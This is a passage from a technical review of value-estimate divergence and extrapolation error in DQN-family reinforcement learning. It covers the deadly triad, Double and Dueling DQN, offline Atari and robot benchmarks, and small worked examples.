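At a discount of 0.99, an update at the second state changes $w$ by $-0.04\alpha w$, compared with $+0.98\alpha w$ at the first. It therefore takes about 25 updates at the second state to undo one at the first. An agent that learned from states in the order it met them would make those updates, because it visits the first state once and then stays in the second. With one update at each state, the total change is $\alpha(6\gamma - 5)w$, so $w$ moves away from zero whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found the same threshold for a method that fits both states together in each round.

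Taking away any one of the three ingredients stops the growth:

- With a separate table entry for each state, the first estimate would settle at $\gamma$ times the second. This could be wrong, but it would be finite.
- With observed returns as targets instead of bootstrapping, every target would be zero and the weight would shrink.
- With states drawn as often as the process visits them, the second state would dominate. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved convergence under this condition for linear functions.

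A target network slows the growth in this example but doesn't stop it. If the learner fits the first state's value to a target computed from a frozen copy of the weight, $w$ approaches $2\gamma$ times the copy. At a discount of 0.99, the weight nearly doubles with each new copy, and after ten copies it is more than 900 times its starting value.

### How often this happens in Atari

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) examined how often DQN and its relatives behave like this. They tested all 336 combinations of four kinds of target, three lengths of return, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling from the replay buffer. They ran each combination three times on each of 57 games, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual training. They tracked the largest absolute action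 value throughout each run and called it "soft divergence" when that value passed 100.

No run diverged so far that its numbers became too large for the computer to represent. Soft divergence was common, though, and how often it occurred depended heavily on the target.

| Target | Network that chooses the next action | Network that values it | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | online | online | 61% |
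| Inverse Double Q-learning | target | online | 33% |
| DQN | target | target | below 33% |
| Double DQN | online | target | about 10% |

The first two rows both value the action with the network in training, so the fall from 61% to 33% comes from separating the choice of action from its valuation. Inverse Double Q-learning and Double DQN both separate them, so the further fall to about 10% comes mainly from taking the value from a network that stays fixed between copies. Each remedy helps without the other, which suggests that maximization bias and unstable bootstrapping both contribute.

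A multi-step target adds up several observed rewards before it uses an estimate. With ten steps, the estimate is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, instead of 0.99. For plain Q-learning, impossible values appeared in 94% of runs with one step and 21% with ten. The smaller multiplier probably explains only part of this drop, because in the two-state example the target would need 69 steps before the learned weight stopped growing. States ten steps apart in a game may also look less alike than consecutive states, so raising one estimate raises the other less. However, multi-step targets are noisier and include rewards from recorded actions that the greedy policy might not take.

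Plain Q-learning produced impossible values more often with larger networks, in 67% of runs compared with 53% for small ones. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a network with enough capacity could treat states separately, as a table does. Double DQN produced impossible values in near 10% of runs at every network size.

Prioritized replay draws a transition with probability proportional to a power of its last error. With a power of 2, a transition with three times the error is drawn nine times as often. This moves the training data further from what the agent encounters. For plain Q-learning, the rate rose from 52% with uniform draws to 77% with the strongest prioritization. For Double DQN, it rose from 2% to 23%. Giving the over-represented transitions smaller updates lowered the rate by up to 10 percentage points.

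Estimates often grew past a million early in training and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding a second adjustable weight to the two-state example, which made the values grow at first and then return to zero. Checking only the finished network can therefore miss earlier divergence that disrupted much of the training.

### Impossible values and scores

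Settings that produced impossible action values usually had lower scores. One-step returns often led to both impossible values and low scores, while ten-step returns led to fewer impossible values and better scores. Strong prioritization was associated with high values and low scores.

Some plain Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the actions stayed in roughly the right order. The largest networks were among the best performers despite having the most impossible values under plain Q-learning. The best setting used plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay, but no target network or correction for maximization bias.

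This result doesn't show that plain Q-learning is the best choice in general, because the runs were short and the highest of 336 noisy scores is likely to be too high. The link between values and scores is also a correlation across settings. One-step returns, for example, propagate information about rewards more slowly, which could lower early scores even if the values stayed realistic. But the result suggests that longer returns can provide much of the benefit of the other two remedies.

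### Telling the two causes apart

The simplest test is to replace DQN's target with Double DQN's and change nothing else. If learning becomes more stable, as it did in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, maximization bias probably contributed. It may not be the only cause. Bootstrapping can amplify an initial error that comes from the bias, so removing the bias may stabilize learning even if the network has other sources of instability.

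The size and sign of the values also help distinguish maximization bias from instability. At a discount of 0.99, the accumulated bias is at most 99 times the bias of a single backup, so reaching 100 from a true value of zero would take a bias of about 1 at every backup. With four equally good actions, a bias that large requires errors with a standard deviation of about 1, which is as large as the largest possible reward. A steady overestimate of a few points fits maximization bias well, while growth by a constant factor suggests instability. Large negative values also suggest instability, because taking a maximum pushes values up, whereas a weight that starts at −1 in the two-state example diverges to minus infinity.

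A more decisive test is to remove the maximum from the training target by freezing a copy of the network as a fixed policy and training a new network to estimate that policy's values from the same replay buffer. The target uses the new network's value for the action the frozen policy picks, so the new network's errors don't affect which action is chosen. If the estimates still far exceed the policy's returns, maximization bias can't be the main cause.

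A rising training loss can also be a sign of diverging value estimates, but a small loss doesn't rule out maximization bias, because a network can fit biased targets closely. When Hussing and colleagues trained simulated robots with 32 updates per step, the estimates exploded even for states and actions in the training data, and the loss rose with them. In a more extreme test, they collected 1,000 transitions and then made as many as 100,000 updates before collecting more. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions reduced the divergence, which suggests that overestimating untried actions helped start it. Once the agent resumed acting, it took a long time to unlearn the inflated estimates.

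If the evidence points to maximization bias, the remedy is to choose the action with one value estimate and evaluate it with another, using either Double DQN's target or a second trained value function. Hussing and colleagues' networks already used the lower of two estimates in each target, which is a stronger correction than Double DQN's, but they still diverged. Rescaling the last hidden layer's output to length 1 worked, and it left only the final layer to set the size of the values.

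The first remedies for instability are a target network, longer returns and milder prioritization. There is also some theoretical support for penalizing large weights. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that linear off-policy methods converge if the target copy changes slowly, the learner penalizes large weights and the input features are small enough relative to the penalty. In the two-state example, adding a penalty of $\eta w^2$ to the squared error at the first state changes the fitted weight from $2\gamma$ times the frozen copy to $2\gamma/(1+\eta)$ times. At a discount of 0.99, the weight shrinks if $\eta$ exceeds 0.98. The correct weight in that example is zero, but in a problem with nonzero rewards, a penalty that strong could cut a correct estimate roughly in half.

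## Why fixed data breaks all three estimators

A DQN, Double DQN or Dueling DQN trained on a fixed log still assigns values to actions that nobody took. The training targets can use those values, and the log contains no data that could correct them.

### Extrapolation error and its sources

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error. This is the error in the estimated value of an out-of-distribution action, one that the log rarely or never contains in similar states. It enters training when the target for a logged transition uses such an action at the next state. Fujimoto et al. attribute it to absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

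If the data contain no examples of an action in a given state, the network's value estimate for that action depends on its starting weights and on what it learned from other examples. Suppose doctors gave a drug only to severely ill patients. The network learns to estimate the drug's value from those patients, then applies the same weights to mild cases, where the drug may do harm.

Model bias arises when an action's outcomes vary and the log contains too few samples of them. Suppose an action brings a return of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is 1. If the log contains the action only once, and it happened to succeed, Q-learning will estimate its value as 10.

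Training mismatch can occur even when the data are sufficient. The loss gives every logged transition equal weight, so the network fits common actions best. If the learned policy relies on an action that makes up only one transition in a thousand, the estimate of that action's value may be inaccurate. Giving rare transitions more weight can help, but only if the log contains some.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed that Q-learning with a table of action values, trained on a log, converges to the optimal values of a different problem. In that problem, each logged action leads to each next state as often as it did in the log, and any action missing from the log ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its arbitrary initial value in the table. If the environment is deterministic, the log gives the exact value of any policy that uses only logged transitions, even if each transition was recorded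 only once.

### How it differs from maximization bias

More samples reduce model bias and the noise that causes maximization bias. But if an action is missing from the log, a million more transitions of the other actions provide no evidence about its outcome, so the network can only extrapolate its value. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, treat maximization bias and extrapolation as separate causes of overestimation. They conclude that extrapolation dominates on logged data, because Double DQN still overestimated severely on logs of Atari play.

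The two errors also combine. Extrapolation error can be negative or positive, but taking the maximum tends to select the positive errors. If a state has 17 unlogged actions, and each estimate is independently as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that all 17 are too low is 1 in 131,072.

Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) add in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* that errors may vary much more for actions outside the data. Suppose two equally good actions have value estimates with independent normal errors of mean zero. If both errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum estimate is 0.056 too high on average. If one action is unlogged and its error has a standard deviation of 1, the average excess is 0.40. Collecting a hundred times as many samples of the logged action would cut its error's standard deviation to 0.01, but the average excess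 would still be 0.40.

### One state and one unlogged action

This illustrative example, which is not from the literature, has one state and two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 0 and returns to the same state, while "leave" gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The log contains only "stay". The correct values are 0 for "stay" and −1 for "leave".

The network starts with a value of 0 for "stay" and $g = 0.1$ for "leave". Because the two outputs share weights, "leave" also receives a fraction $k$ of every change in the value of "stay". If "stay" has the value $x$, then "leave" has the value $g + kx$. This is the higher of the two throughout training, so the target for "stay" is $\gamma(g + kx)$. The value settles where it equals its target:

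$$x = \gamma(g + kx) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{\gamma g}{1 - \gamma k}$$

At a discount of 0.99, this gives the following values.

| Fraction passed on, $k$ | Learned value of "stay" (correct: 0) | Learned value of "leave" (correct: −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1/3 | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| above 1.0101 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

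The first row is the table case that Fujimoto and colleagues analyzed, in which the estimated value of "leave" is 0.1. In the other rows, each rise in the value of "stay" also raises the value of "leave", which raises the next target. Fakoor and colleagues describe the same cycle in networks, where inflated targets raise the values of logged actions, which then raise the values of unlogged ones.

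Neither the training loss nor the limit on possible returns exposes the overestimate. Once the values settle, the loss is zero even when "stay" is 9.9 too high, and a value of 10 is well below the limit of 100.

The greedy policy chooses "leave" in every row and loses 1, whereas copying the log would lose nothing. A small error is enough to ruin the policy, even if the values never grow. If "leave" had started at −0.1, the value of "stay" would have remained at 0 and the policy would have been right, although −0.1 is also far above the correct value of −1.

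Extrapolation error can spoil a policy even if it never enters a training target. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, using a method that estimates values from similar logged cases. One action earns 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, and the log contains only the best action in each state. With a discount of 0.99, the method correctly values the logged actions at 50.25 in the first state and 49.75 in the second. But the log contains the rewarding action only in the first state, so the method assigns that action a value of 50.25 in both states. The greedy policy then takes it in the second state too, where it earns nothing.

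### When the values grow without limit

In the one-state example, training only "stay" must move "leave" slightly more than it moves "stay" for the values to diverge. With $k = 1.1$, the value of "stay" passes 5,600 after 100 full backups, each of which sets it to its current target.

In a neural network, an update can affect another action more than the one it trains. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a two-layer network, where raising the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) raised the output at the distant point (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Such networks become nearly linear far from the data, so a small change in slope has a large effect there.

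Yue and colleagues derived a condition for a single transition that matches the threshold above. Let $\phi(z)$ be the gradient of the network's output at the state-action pair $z$ with respect to the weights. A small update at the logged pair $z$ changes the output at the next pair $z^*$ in proportion to $\phi(z^*)\cdot\phi(z)$, and its own output in proportion to $\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z)$. The gap between the estimate and its target widens if

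$$\gamma\,\phi(z^*)\cdot\phi(z) \;>\; \phi(z)\cdot\phi(z)$$

The fraction $k$ is the ratio of these two products, so the condition is $k > 1/\gamma$. For a whole dataset, the products form a matrix, and the values diverge if any eigenvalue has a positive real part.

They tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of logged data for simulated robots. When they varied the discount factor, the largest eigenvalue was positive in the runs whose values later passed a million. In one run with plain gradient descent, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the values would become infinite at step 605, and training collapsed at that step. With Adam, the more common optimizer, the values of a three-layer network grew roughly with the cube of the number of steps, so runaway growth need not be exponential. The analysis assumes the chosen next actions have stopped changing, and it leaves out slowly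 averaged target networks. A frozen target network would slow the growth without stopping it, as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, also distinguish between weak and strong generalization. If a network generalizes little, the values of actions missing from the data stay near where they started, so the values learned from them are wrong but need not diverge. Strong generalization can create the feedback loop. They proved that a simplified update is stable if the data includes every state-action pair and updating one pair has little effect on the others. At a discount of 0.99, the combined influence of all other pairs on any one pair must be less than about 1/200 of that pair's influence on itself. They call this condition extremely restrictive, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so a network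 that violates it may still train well.

Continuous-action networks that take the action as an input can extrapolate beyond the range of logged actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports an experiment where the training targets used only logged actions, with no maximum over actions. In four robot datasets, the logged actions averaged 62% to 84% of the largest possible size, but the actions with the highest learned values were at 95% to 99%. A DQN has a separate output for each action, so it has no range of action inputs to extrapolate beyond, but its outputs can still extrapolate to unfamiliar states.

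### Double DQN on the same log

In the one-state example, Double DQN's online network selects "leave", and the target network, an older copy with the same kind of error, evaluates it. If the target network's value for "stay" is $x^-$, the Double DQN target is $\gamma(g + kx^-)$. DQN's target is the same, because "leave" also has the highest value in the target network, so every figure in the table is unchanged.

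Two independently trained networks would change the result but not solve the problem. Suppose $k = 0$ and each network's initial value for "leave" is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1. The networks use Double Q-learning targets, and the agent acts on the average of their action values.

| Starting values of "leave" | Probability | Average learned value of "stay" | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
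| both +0.1 | 1/4 | +0.10 | leave |
| one +0.1, one −0.1 | 1/2 | −0.10 | leave |
| both −0.1 | 1/4 | 0 | stay |

On average, the value of "stay" is now about −0.02, compared with +0.05 for a single network with the same random start. Reducing the overestimation has made the policy worse. It is right only a quarter of the time, whereas a single network would be right half the time. In the mixed case, the networks' values for "leave" average 0, while the false target has pushed "stay" below 0.

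Van Hasselt's proof that a second set of values removes the upward bias does not apply here, because it requires those values to be right on average. In this example, they average 0 for an action worth −1, and the log contains no data to correct them. A second network would still help with noise in the rewards of logged actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether differences between networks' value estimates could reveal which actions lack data. They trained groups of 4 and 10 networks on a million transitions from an expert controlling a simulated robot, and trained a policy to choose the actions for which the estimates differed least. The values became stable, and the larger group estimated the uncertainty better, but neither group kept the policy to the expert's actions, and its performance suffered. Networks with the same design and data can produce similar wrong values, so similar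 estimates are weak evidence that a value is right.

### Dueling DQN on the same log

In a dueling network, the shared state value makes $k$ positive. With two actions, a dueling table moves the untaken action a third as far as the taken one, so the false value of "stay" is 0.148 instead of 0.099. With 18 actions, the fraction is 17/35, and the false value would be 0.19 if all the unlogged actions started at 0.1. The fraction stays below one half in a table, so the two streams alone cannot make the values grow without bound. In a network, the shared hidden layers also affect $k$ and could raise it.

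The mean-expansion layer, which reduced DQN's overestimation in all 57 Atari games, would have a larger effect in this example. With two actions and its usual setting, it moves the untaken action's value 4/5 as far as the taken action's, giving "stay" a false value of 0.48. The Atari agents could test their estimates by acting, so their results may not apply to learning from logged data.

Combining the Double DQN target with a dueling network does not help, because the online and target networks still have the same error in their estimates for "leave".

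### What happens when the agent can act

Suppose the agent now acts once from the row where $k = 1$, where the estimates are 9.9 for "stay" and 10 for "leave". It takes "leave", loses 1, and the episode ends, so the target for this transition is exactly −1, with no bootstrapped value. Once the network has learned this target, "stay" has the higher estimate and the greedy policy is right.

The false value of "stay" lasts longer, because its target is now 0.99 times its own value. Each full backup removes only 1% of what remains:

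$$9.9 \times 0.99^n < 0.1 \quad\text{when}\quad n \ge 458$$

The fall from 9.9 to 0.1 therefore takes roughly 460 full backups, ignoring any direct effect that training "leave" has on "stay". If a target network stays frozen for 10,000 steps at a time, each copy allows at most one full backup, so the values take about 4.6 million steps to fall that far, although the policy can recover much sooner.

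In online correction, an overestimated action value leads the agent to collect the missing data. Fakoor and colleagues regard this as a critical benefit of continued interaction. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error can help exploration because it leads the agent to try actions it knows little about.

Online learning does not correct underestimates in the same way as overestimates. Suppose leaving gives a reward of 1, but the network values it at −0.1. The greedy policy stays forever and never discovers the reward, so the agent needs some other reason to try leaving. If it takes a random action 10% of the time, it will choose "leave" about once in 20 steps. When the agent learns only from a log, the mistake is permanent. The learned policy misses a real reward, but the error does not inflate any targets or lead the policy to pursue a reward that doesn't exist.

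### The original continuous-control experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether standard algorithms could learn from data that the algorithms had not collected themselves. They mainly tested DDPG, which trains a Q-network for continuous actions and a second network to choose the action. Their main test environment was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In every setting, they trained a new agent from random weights and never let it add to the data.

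| Setting | Data | Result for the new DDPG agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | all 1 million steps of another agent's training, with strong action noise (0.5) for wide coverage | very unstable values and performance well below the agent that collected the data |
| Concurrent | another agent's buffer as it grows over 1 million steps, with ordinary action noise (0.1); both agents learn from it | worse than the acting agent in every trial |
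| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a trained expert | soon chose non-expert actions; values diverged and learning failed |
| Imperfect demonstrations | 100,000 expert transitions, with 30% random actions and noise (0.3) on the rest | poor performance |

The concurrent setting shows the effect of acting most clearly. Both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same buffer, but only the acting agent had stable values. When it overrated an action, it tried that action and the result entered the buffer. The other agent overrated different actions, which the buffer might never contain. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the states the agents' initial policies would visit, which were enough to produce large extrapolation errors.

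Although the expert's data were the best available, they contain little evidence that other actions are worse, because an expert rarely makes mistakes. This helps explain the imitation result. The log in the one-state example likewise contains only the correct action.

The same experiments included a version of DQN that divided each action dimension into 10 settings, and its value estimates were also unstable. The failure therefore isn't limited to DDPG, which uses a second network to choose actions. However, this version differed from the Atari algorithm because its target averaged the highest value from each dimension, and the experiments do not show how often an ordinary DQN with a short list of actions would fail.

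Off-policy data did not always cause failure. On two much smaller problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps of random behavior. The random policy was far from the one the agent needed to learn, but its data covered these small problems well enough, so coverage seems to matter more than the quality of the logged policy.

Gulcehre and colleagues found something similar in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation tasks. They made one log from a trained agent and another from the same agent with 25% random actions. R2D2, a value-based agent from the DQN family, did better with the noisier log, while an agent that copied the recorded actions did worse with it. Random actions are bad examples to imitate, but they can give Q-learning evidence about actions the trained agent would avoid.

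Missing transitions can hurt learning even when the behaviour policy is unchanged. Yue and colleagues kept random fractions of D4RL's robot data, which broke up the complete trajectories. In a complete trajectory, each transition's next state is usually the start of the following transition, so the network also trains the value of at least one action there. All the methods they tested scored much lower with 10% of the transitions and very poorly with 1%, where the values diverged even in methods designed for logged data.

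### Longer horizons

A fixed log can cause problems even when it has good coverage. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained DQN on a task called combination-lock. The states form a line, and each state has two actions. The correct one moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, with no discounting. The researchers varied the length of the line from 256 to 4,096 states.

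One experiment compared one-step targets with 64-step targets. Both versions used Double Q-learning, and each had its own dataset that uniformly covered the actions or sequences it needed. Each agent trained for 5 million gradient steps. As the line grew longer, the success rate fell faster for one-step DQN than for the 64-step version.

One-step and 64-step DQN fit their training targets about equally well, but one-step DQN's estimates were much further from the correct values. Its errors also grew with distance from the goal. Park and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating through bootstrapping. If every target on a path of 4,096 steps added an error of 0.01, the total would reach about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates gave little or no improvement.

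The data included every action, so missing actions cannot explain the result. The experiment shows that errors can build up over long horizons even with good coverage and Double Q-learning. With poor coverage, extrapolation error would accumulate through the same chain of targets.

Longer returns also reduce the feedback in the one-state example. A 64-step target multiplies the estimate by 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53, instead of 0.99. With $k = 1$, the false value of "stay" falls from 9.9 to 0.11, and the values grow without bound only if $k$ exceeds 1.90. The values are far more accurate, but "leave" still has the higher estimate, at 0.21, so the greedy policy still makes the wrong choice.

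Park and colleagues tested whether more data would help on four difficult simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion transitions per task. All four standard offline methods failed completely on the hardest task. One method improved substantially on many of the tasks when it used longer returns. These methods were not DQN, but the results suggest that collecting more of the same data does not reliably overcome a long horizon.

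Park and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the logged behavior is nearly optimal over short stretches, because longer returns include the rewards of later logged actions. If a good action was usually followed by poor ones, a 64-step target will undervalue it. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even in simple deterministic problems with unlimited data.

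## When plain DQN has learned from a log and when it has not

Extrapolation error sometimes ruins a network trained on fixed data. Researchers who tested this on Atari games reached very different conclusions. In one set of experiments, many networks trained only on logs outplayed the agent that had produced the data. In two others, similar networks usually did worse than the agent they learned from, and some lost a good policy they had started with. Most of the difference seems to come from how varied the recorded behavior was, although the learning algorithm and the scoring method also matter.

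### Training on another agent's whole history

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained five ordinary DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and saved every transition. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, which gives 50 million transitions. The 300 logs form the DQN Replay Dataset. Each log runs from nearly random play to the agent's final policy, whereas an ordinary replay buffer would have kept only the latest million transitions.

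The researchers then trained new networks from random weights on these logs alone. They tested each network in the game at regular intervals and reported the best score, averaged over five runs. On their scale, random play is 0% and the fully trained online DQN is 100%, so the percentages cannot be compared with human-normalized scores. If random play earns 200 points and the online DQN earns 1,200, an offline network that earns 944 scores 74.4%.

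The table gives the median over the 60 games and the number of games in which the offline network beat the online DQN.

| Network trained on the log | Median, same number of updates as online DQN | Games won | Median, five times as many updates | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimizer | 74.4% | 10 | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with Adam | 104.6% | 39 | 111.9% | 41 |
| Ensemble-DQN | 92.5% | 26 | 111.0% | 39 |
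| Averaged Ensemble-DQN | 88.6% | 24 | 112.1% | 43 |
| QR-DQN | 115.0% | 44 | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 103.7% | 35 | 123.8% | 49 |

The original DQN did not learn well even from this very large log. It beat the online agent in only 10 of the 60 games, and training it five times as long raised that to 17. Replacing its optimizer, RMSProp, with Adam added 30 points to the median with the same number of updates. Agarwal and colleagues left the explanation to later research.

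The online DQN whose score counts as 100% was trained with RMSProp, so the 104.6% for offline DQN with Adam reflects a better optimizer as well as the switch to logged data. An online DQN with Adam might also have passed 100%. C51, a stronger online algorithm, scored 119% on the same scale.

QR-DQN gives each action 200 outputs instead of one. Together they approximate the distribution of possible returns, and their average is the action value. If an action returns 0 half the time and 10 the other half, about half of its outputs should end up near 0 and half near 10, for an average of 5. The greedy policy still takes the action with the highest average.

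Random ensemble mixture (REM) also has 200 outputs per action, but each is a separate estimate of the action value. For every batch, REM draws random weights that add up to 1 and trains the weighted average of the estimates towards a target computed with the same weights. Suppose there are only two estimates. At the next state, the first is 2 for action A and 5 for action B, and the second is 6 for A and 4 for B. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, A averages 5.0 and B averages 4.25, so the target uses 5.0. Taking each estimate's maximum before averaging would give 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.75.

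Averaging the estimates before taking the maximum never gives a higher result than taking the maximum first, so it should reduce maximization bias. This probably doesn't fully explain REM's success, because Averaged Ensemble-DQN also averages its estimates in the target and scored 12 points lower after the longer training. The researchers suggest that the random weights make training more robust, much as randomly switching off parts of a network does in other kinds of machine learning. Neither REM nor QR-DQN specifically handles actions missing from the log. If all 200 of REM's estimates for an unlogged action are too high, every weighted average of them is too high.

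The scoring also favored the offline networks somewhat. Each score was the best result from repeated tests, and the offline networks trained longer, so they had about 1,000 tests compared with the online agent's 200. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of tests. The researchers also saw scores fall after a certain number of updates. They could stop at the best point because they could test the networks in the game, but someone who has only a log must choose when to stop without such tests.

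### How much of the history was needed

On five games, the researchers trained QR-DQN and REM, but not plain DQN, on random fractions of the recorded trajectories for the longer period. With 10% of the data, or 5 million transitions, both networks played about as well as the online DQN in most of these games. With 1%, or 500,000 transitions, their scores collapsed and the training loss diverged.

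A random tenth of the trajectories still contains play from every stage of training, so a further test kept only the first 20 million frames (also 5 million transitions), which come from agents early in their training. QR-DQN and REM beat the best policy in that data on most games. A log of mediocre play can evidently support a better policy, at least if the play is varied. A network that copied the recorded actions did poorly on the full dataset, so the successful networks must have used the rewards to separate good behavior from bad.

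Gulcehre and colleagues reduced the size of Atari logs in a similar way for Double DQN. On the nine games they examined, its overestimation grew as the log shrank. They compared it with a network that took greedy actions only at test time and whose training target used the next action in the log, as SARSA does, instead of the action with the highest estimate. The two had similar median scores on the full logs, but the SARSA-style network did considerably better on the smaller ones. Using a maximum in the target thus seems to do more harm when data are scarce.

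A log of a long training run is not always enough for a new network to learn well. Gulcehre and colleagues also recorded R2D2 agents learning four DeepMind Lab tasks, and trained new R2D2 networks on 300 million of the recorded transitions. The new networks performed poorly, even though this was six times as much data as Agarwal and colleagues had for each run of an Atari game. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the logs still had low coverage, because the agent sees only part of its surroundings and the environments vary a great deal.

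### A log from one frozen policy

The agents that generated the DQN Replay Dataset changed throughout training, but deployed systems often run one policy for a fixed period. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues designed the test in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) to resemble that situation. For each of nine Atari games, they trained a DQN for 10 million steps, froze it, and used it to collect 10 million new transitions. It took random actions 20% of the time in 80% of the episodes, and 0.1% of the time in the rest. If both kinds of episode were equally long, about 16% of the actions in the log were random.

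The researchers trained DQN, QR-DQN and REM on this log for 10 million updates, four times as many as the online DQN had made. All three performed poorly. Even QR-DQN, the best of them, generally did worse than the noisy policy that had collected the data, so copying that policy would usually have worked better.

Drops in score coincided with diverging value estimates, and the methods with the best scores had stable estimates. Some methods designed for logged data did much better, including a version of DQN that considers only actions reasonably common in the log. KL-Control, also designed for logged data, showed that estimates can diverge downward too. It often played well at first, then failed as its estimates fell far below zero. It kept playing well in Enduro and Seaquest, where its estimates remained stable.

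These results show that extrapolation error affects ordinary Atari networks as well as the robot controllers in Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's earlier experiments. But the correlation between unstable values and low scores does not prove that the unstable values caused all of the failure.

### Two agents with the same training data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much an agent's learning depends on choosing its own actions. They trained Double DQN agents in pairs. The two networks in a pair started with different random weights and received identical batches in the same order, but only the active agent played the game during training, while the passive agent played only in tests.

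Across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally performed much worse than the active ones. The same happened with R2D2 and on several smaller tasks. Pong was one of the few easy cases. It has only three actions, and in many states the choice between them has no lasting effect.

Halfway through training, the two greedy policies chose different actions in more than 75% of the states in the replay buffer, on average. This figure overstates the harm, because many of those choices are probably between actions of nearly equal value. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent preferred, but their values for other actions were less closely related, because the active agent's choices had supplied little data about them.

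In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some action values, and the errors grew during training. To test whether bad targets were the cause, the researchers computed the passive agent's targets using the active agent's networks, which chose the next action, supplied its value, or did both. When the active agent's networks did both, the two agents trained towards the same targets. The passive agent then no longer overestimated relative to the active one, but its scores improved only slightly, and it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

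Identical targets are not enough because each transition gives a target only for the recorded action. In another test, the researchers trained all of the passive network's outputs to match the active network's, including those for actions the active agent had not taken. The difference in scores shrank greatly and disappeared in some games. The passive network could therefore represent a good policy in those games, but had lacked information about the other actions.

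### Failure without bootstrapping

In further tests, Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally for part of its run and then froze its policy. A copy with the same weights continued to train on new data from the frozen policy. The copy started with a good policy, yet its scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

The researchers then removed the maximum from the target, so the copy only had to estimate the value of the frozen policy. It did this first with SARSA and then by fitting the observed returns directly, without bootstrapping. The errors on the recorded actions became small, but the greedy policy's performance still collapsed. A network restarted from random weights never scored above random play.

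As in the one-state example, a network can estimate the logged action's value correctly and still assign a higher value to a worse action that the log does not contain. In a long game, even rare mistakes of this kind can be disastrous. If a network makes a fatal choice in one state out of 200, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Its average error over the log could still be very small.

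Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its main cause. Their evidence is strong for data from a single, mostly greedy policy, but it does not show that bootstrapping is harmless in other settings. Gulcehre and colleagues' network without the maximum worked well on varied Atari logs and was better than Double DQN on small ones, so the choice of target mattered on those logs.

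A stable value estimate thus does not guarantee a good policy, and a network can still learn a good policy when its value estimates are impossible. In a small example from his bachelor's thesis, *Addressing Bootstrapping Errors in Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, Gallo trained DQN on the full training history of another DQN in CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it balances a pole, up to 500 steps. The offline network scored 440 on average, although its average value estimate for the starting state was 209. With a discount of 0.99, the true value cannot exceed 99.3.

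### More variety or more data

The experiments differed in several ways at once, and the table compares their main settings. The last row is calculated from the number of updates, the batch size of 32 and the size of the log.

| | DQN Replay Dataset | Single-policy log | Active and passive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 60 | 9 | 57, with most variations on 4 |
| Transitions available at one time | 50 million | 10 million | 1 million |
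| Source of the data | every version of a DQN during training | one frozen, partly trained DQN | recent versions of the active agent |
| Reported score | best during training | throughout training | throughout training |
| Average uses of each transition | 8 or 40 | 32 | 8 |

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Agarwal and colleagues to dataset size. Size alone cannot explain all three results, because QR-DQN and REM did well with 5 million transitions from a changing DQN but poorly with 10 million from a frozen one. Excessive repetition cannot explain the failure on the single-policy log either, because the networks there used each transition about 32 times, while those trained on a tenth of the DQN Replay Dataset used each one about 400 times.

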